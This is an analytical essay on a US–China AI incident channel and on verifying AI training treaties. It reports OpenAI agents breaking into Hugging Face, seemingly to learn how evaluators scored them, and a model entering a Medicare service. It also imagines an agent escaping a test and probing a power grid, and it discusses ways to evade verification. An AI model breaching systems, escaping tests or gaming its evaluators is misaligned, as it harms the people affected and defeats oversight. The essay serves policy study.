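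American accounts of these meetings have previously claimed more agreement than Chinese ones. After the May summit, the White House announced that the leaders had agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Xi may well have agreed with Trump about military AI, since human control is one of Xi's own themes. The Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons, but it is firmer evidence of agreement because both governments put it in writing.

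That day, Trump and Xi signed a declaration with President Vladimir Putin that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They could have repeated the Lima statement's commitment to human control and added Russia to it, but the text in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) does not mention AI. They set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At a press conference the next day, Trump offered few results from the trip beyond a joint statement, according to Ordoñez's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

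It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November. According to The Straits Times, Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would itself advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the presidents' conversation as the round. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview describes officials comparing testing methods.

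Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They mainly have trade matters left to settle, including tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries. Officials could write AI commitments into that plan, but neither government has said it will.

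### How a warning would travel

Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and starts probing the computers of a Chinese electricity company. The company's engineers see an attack from American servers. They can't tell whether criminals, the US military or a runaway program is responsible.

An incident channel is meant to give them that information before anyone retaliates. The developer notices the escape and tells an American agency. An official there decides the event is serious enough to report and sends a message giving the model's name, the time, the systems it has reached and whether it is still running. A Chinese official on duty confirms receipt and tells the engineers, who can block the right connections. The two officials then exchange updates until the agent stops.

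The governments have not publicly said what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side must do after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Bessent first described reportable incidents as those that could affect national security, and later as serious incidents involving a country's own models. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes cites, warns that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

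The two governments may have agreed on more in private, and they have good reason to keep contact details secret. They have less reason to hide the threshold for reporting accidents, because companies need to know it.

### What older agreements required

Berkowitz notes that some people compare the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up the original hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Later agreements were more precise about when to send a warning.

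| Agreement | When to send a message | Who handles it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | In an emergency, as leaders judge | Operators on duty day and night | Prompt delivery to the other leader |
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | At once, after an unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation that could lead to war | The hotline, if urgent | The owner tries to make the weapon harmless |
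| US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972 | After collisions and similar incidents | Naval attachés | Regular meetings to review incidents |
| Convention on nuclear accidents, 1986 | When a radioactive release may affect safety in another country | Permanent contact points | Prompt answers to affected countries, as far as practicable |
| US–China AI channel, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public |

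The 1963 US–Soviet hotline worked without a written threshold for when to use it because it was for leaders, who could decide for themselves what was serious. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, they used it to explain their intentions and fleet movements. An AI channel would also have to carry technical warnings from more junior officials, who would need a written rule to rely on when telling a rival about an American failure.

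The 1986 convention is probably the most useful model. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later. Both the United States and China belong to it, which shows that rivals can accept a duty to report accidents without first trusting each other. But a government that hides a large radioactive release is likely to be found out, because its neighbours can measure the fallout. Concealment is more tempting with a stray AI agent, which may leave little evidence of who built it.

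A line also does not guarantee that anyone will answer it. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. If Chinese leaders are still inclined to withhold calls when relations are bad, the AI channel could fail in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

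### Two accidents from 2026

Two accidents with OpenAI's models happened shortly before the governments agreed on the channel. They can't show whether the channel works, but they help show what different thresholds would cover.

In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluators scored them. In June, during an internal exercise, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

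| Possible threshold | Hugging Face | Medicare service |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to the other country's security | Possibly | No |
| A serious incident involving a country's own model | Probably | Doubtful |
| Any agent that enters outside systems without permission | Yes | Yes |

Whether the Hugging Face attack warranted a warning to China depends on whether the agents endangered China. Chinese companies publish their models on the platform, and an intruder who altered the files could harm anyone who downloaded them. A cautious American official would have sent a warning, but one worried about embarrassing America's leading AI company could have argued that the attack did not concern China because an American developer had attacked an American platform.

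The Medicare breach would have triggered a warning only under the broadest threshold. That threshold could produce so many warnings that officials would stop reading them carefully. Chinese emergency guidelines already grade incidents by severity. The two governments could do the same, sending immediate warnings about the worst incidents and a monthly list of the rest.

Even then, the Medicare warning might have arrived three months late. The US government can pass on only what it knows, and AI developers have no general federal duty to report accidents. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key element missing from the proposed channel. To warn each other promptly, the US government will need prompt reports from American companies, and the Chinese government will need them from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

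The channel would also not have helped Australia, the country the breach affected. A common minimum would need a wider duty to warn any country in danger, like the one in the nuclear convention.

### Reasons to warn and reasons to stay silent

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes the best argument for the channel, telling Lim and Kok that it rests on vulnerabilities both countries share and so does not depend on trust. He wants named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures, largely what the governments have yet to announce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks other countries may copy the mechanism. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these, according to EconoTimes.

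Harjani agrees that the channel would be easy to set up, but doubts that the two countries will use it effectively or compete any less because of it. A government that reports an accident admits a failure and may reveal what its newest model can do. It may also invite lawsuits or sanctions. It therefore has the most reason to send a warning when the other side would notice the accident anyway.

A rough calculation shows why the governments' habits matter. Suppose Chinese officials detect an attack by American AI agents and see a 40% chance that it is an accident. They expect Washington to send a warning after 90% of accidents, and to send a false one as cover for 30% of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, they should put the chance of an accident at:

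(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 67%

If no warning arrives, the chance falls to:

(0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 9%

So once officials have learned to rely on a channel, silence looks hostile, and hiding an accident is riskier than it would be without the channel. If Washington rarely used the line, sending warnings after only 20% of accidents and 10% of attacks, the channel would barely help: a warning would raise the estimated chance that an incident was an accident to just 57%, and silence would lower it to 37%. This supports Kelly and colleagues' argument that the two countries need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

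Routine messages would be an easy way to begin. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour, partly by sending each other passages of literature. American and Chinese officials could run a weekly test and a yearly exercise with an invented accident, without revealing anything about a real AI model.

### What the first real message would show

Either government would make the most convincing first use of the line by reporting an accident at one of its own laboratories within a day or two, before the other side or the press had noticed it. This would show that the government was willing to embarrass itself to keep the agreement. A warning about an accident already in the newspapers would show only that the line works.

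The recipient's response to a warning would be just as informative. If Chinese officials confirmed an American warning, asked technical questions and protected their networks, American officials would have a reason to send another. If Chinese officials published the warning to embarrass the US government, or if American officials used a Chinese warning to justify new sanctions, the country that sent it might never send another.

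A long silence on the channel would be harder to interpret, because there may have been no serious accident to report. It would count against the channel only if a case later came to light that plainly deserved a warning. The sceptics would then have good evidence that the September agreement did not hold.

Even a prompt and detailed warning could be false, since a government might describe a deliberate attack as an accident. The government receiving the warning would need a way to check it against its own evidence.

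## Could an agreement be verified?

A government usually has even less evidence about a new model being trained in a rival's data centre than about an accident that reaches its own networks. A treaty limiting training would therefore need ways for each party to verify that the others comply.

People who want a binding treaty argue that voluntary promises fail when the stakes rise. A few weeks' delay for testing matters little to a developer in an ordinary year, but much more if it believes it is about to automate AI research and its competitors are close behind. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown. When Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the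 United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*.

In a trust dilemma, each government is willing to show restraint if it is confident that the others will too, and verification could give it grounds for that confidence. Verification would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that gains by cheating will be deterred only if it expects to be penalized as well as caught.

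### What the treaties would limit

Belfield would back his proposed inspection agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with a Secure Chips Agreement. The agreement would be modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for civilian nuclear technology. Governments would give every advanced chip a unique number, record each change of owner and audit the records at random. This would limit who can buy the chips for large training runs, but would not cap the runs themselves.

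*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much stricter draft treaty. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to halt the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would ban new training runs of that size. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The United States and China would form the first executive council. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist and suggest starting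 with transparency measures.

Proposals like these go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight later proposals. Four of them set an absolute limit on training, all measured in FLOP, but the limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

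Computation is only a proxy for danger, but inspectors can at least count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might approve models based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but finds the science too immature for this.

### Six ways to check

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What a rival could learn | Readiness in 2026 |
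|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres and chip registers | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips sold before the register began | How much computing power a country has, and where | Sales records exist, but no international register |
| Satellites and energy records | Large sites | Small or disguised sites | When a site expands or runs at full power | Satellites in use; energy records need the host's help |
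| On-site inspection | The number of chips and how they are connected | What the chips are computing | Layout, bottlenecks and nearby military work | Used for export checks |
| Records from chips and networks | Code and data that differ from the declaration | Unregistered chips and hidden flaws in hardware | Models and training methods, if the protection fails | Some features on sale, others in development |
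| Re-running samples of training | False accounts of declared training | Undeclared training | Code and data, unless a neutral site does the work | Small pilots |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Trade secrets, if reports are too broad | Could start soon |

A register is practical for new chips because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. China would also have to open the records of its own chip factories. Older chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

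Satellites can find data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

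Inspectors inside a building can count the chips, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without special tools they can learn essentially nothing about what the computers are calculating. Governments already inspect some sites to check that exported chips are where they should be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using export checks to test verification methods for later AI agreements.

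Records can show what the chips did. A chip, or a device on the network cable, turns the data passing through it into a short code called a cryptographic commitment. The code does not reveal the data, but it will not match if the developer later presents different data. The developer could then send the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. Software there would test the data and show inspectors only the result.

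Some recent Nvidia chips have security features that could produce such records. But China and the United States might not trust records from each other's chips, and nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, therefore see more promise in simpler devices outside the chip, which engineers might design and install within months. They leave open how difficult and expensive this would be on a large scale. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic that doesn't require a processor both sides trust.

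To allow re-running, a developer saves copies of a model during training and declares the code and data it used between one copy and the next. Inspectors repeat a random selection of these steps and see whether they get the same result. Suppose the developer divides the training into 10,000 steps and lies about 1% of them. If inspectors repeat 300 steps, the chance that they find at least one lie is:

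1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The partial re-run takes only 3% of the original computation. This assumes that repeating a false step always exposes it, which researchers cannot yet guarantee. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call for tests that detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

The engineering company Amodo is building a pilot system for re-running work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The start-up Lucid Computing has set up a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in sounding optimistic, but publishing failures is a good sign.

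Whistleblowers can report things that instruments can't detect, such as a secret site or an order to falsify records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and nearly ready, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreign inspectors would risk prison, as would an American who disclosed a classified one.

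Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The 2026 pilots are an early part of that work. In November, Chinese and Western researchers found that verification mechanisms still varied in maturity and needed more testing (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

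### How visible a large training run is

A chip like the H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. In practice, a developer might use 40% of that:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4×10¹⁴ operations per second

4×10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5×10¹⁹ operations per day

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5×10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 290 days on 10,000 chips, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. The smaller site would draw about 10 megawatts for most of a year, and the larger one about 100 megawatts for a month. With the same type of chip, a developer can make the site smaller only by making the run longer. Faster chips allow both a smaller site and a shorter run.

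This makes large training runs fairly easy to detect if nobody tries to hide them. A government might be able to hide one, since Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Its rival would have one to ten months to find such a site before the run ended.

The same arithmetic helps explain the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring is supposed to begin.

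Better algorithms make cheating easier every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using about 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP, or 107,000 chip-days. A thousand chips in an ordinary building could do that in three and a half months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. Developers may also learn to spread a training run across many sites, each too small to spot by satellite.

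Copied weights are harder still to detect, because anyone who steals weights or downloads an open-weight model can skip training and run even a very large model on about 20 chips. Baker and colleagues limit most of their methods to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that small-scale use of a frontier model can also be dangerous. Governments would have to rely on protecting the weights and testing models before publication to reduce that danger.

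### What arms control has managed

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt a government would accept. Negotiators of an AI agreement will have to make similar judgements.

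Inspectors have had more success with nuclear materials, which they can weigh and measure. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* suggests the IAEA's inspections of civilian sites in China as a precedent for AI. These inspections show that Beijing can accept foreign inspectors in a sensitive industry. But because China is a recognised nuclear power, it chooses which sites to offer for inspection, and a treaty on AI training could not work if countries had that choice.

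The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match, because chemical plants, like data centres, have mostly peaceful uses. Its inspectors visit ordinary factories in both the United States and China. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, although no government did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Inspection is difficult because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. Daley writes that talks on inspections also failed for political reasons, including disputes over trade secrets and export controls.

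Frontier AI data centres, like missile silos, are large and stay in one place, so outsiders can find them. But the same chips can train a dangerous model or serve customers, much as a fermenter can have several uses in biology. Countries that relied only on satellites to verify an AI treaty would therefore know where the computers were but not what they were being used for.

### Secrecy, civilian use and speed

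Daley's main objection is that evidence of compliance also reveals secrets. Records of how a country uses its chips could show how fast it can mobilise them and which sites do military work. Better analysis, including by AI, would let a rival learn more from the same records. A government that fears this will share less, which gives its rival more doubt and a reason to demand more access.

The best reply is computing that tests private data without revealing it. Lawfare presents this as a way for the United States and China to check each other without giving up secrets. It answers the objection in principle, but Daley notes that researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in only six limited tasks, and not yet against a determined state.

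Another objection is that AI chips are widely used in civilian life, so checking them would mean monitoring universities and small companies. This is a strong objection to a 16-chip limit but a weak one to a rule for sites with thousands of chips, because few organisations own such sites.

The speed of change is the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues would address it by banning research into more capable general AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 verification methods, including automated reviews of code and sting operations. But ideas are harder to detect than data centers, which have visible cooling towers, and if AI systems do more of the research, there will be fewer people to interview.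 Such a ban would also give governments power over scientists that many democracies would reject. Scher and colleagues accept this danger because they think superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

A less ambitious treaty could require governments to declare large training runs without limiting them. Daley uses this as his test case and calls it weaker than a cap but still useful. Such a treaty would extend the incident channel from accidents to planned training. The leading country would keep its lead, and an outdated threshold would do less harm because nobody would be relying on it to prevent a dangerous model. Governments would have to declare runs early, since a warning is of little use once a developer has trained and copied the model.

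### Guardrails that need no inspectors

Many safeguards work without any of this, because outsiders can see the result or because a country benefits from them whatever its rival does.

- Anyone can check whether a video carries an agreed label or a company has published its safety framework.
- Foreign laboratories can download an open-weight model and repeat the safety tests themselves.
- Protecting weights from thieves helps the country that does it, even if its rival is careless.
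- Common test methods and incident forms are useful even when only some countries adopt them.

Outsiders can only partly verify tests of closed models. A foreign tester can test the public version of a model, but cannot tell whether the developer tested it before release or uses a more dangerous version internally. Verifying commitments about unreleased models therefore requires inspectors, trusted records or whistleblowers. These are most important for limits on training, where a rival would gain the most by cheating.

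### A joint experiment

Countries could find out whether verification works by testing it together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. In 1974 the two countries signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but for years the United States did not ratify it, partly because of doubts about verification. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

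For AI, each country could host a cluster of about 1,000 chips with no secret work on it. The host would carry out 40 small training runs and break the agreed rules in 20 of them, chosen at random, for example by using undeclared data or more computation than declared. Visiting experts would look for the violations using only the network records, power readings and re-run samples that a treaty would allow. They might pass if they caught at least 18 of the 20 violations and made no more than one false accusation. A separate team would try to extract planted secrets from the same records. A neutral country could run another test by hiding clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips among ordinary buildings and asking both sides to find them.

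The two governments could reasonably negotiate a limit on large training runs if the visitors passed, the secrets stayed safe and the searchers found the larger hidden clusters. If the secrets leaked, they should probably settle for declarations until the technology improved. If the searchers missed the larger clusters, a limit would depend on chip registers and whistleblowers, and the first problem to solve would be the million or so chips that nobody can account for.
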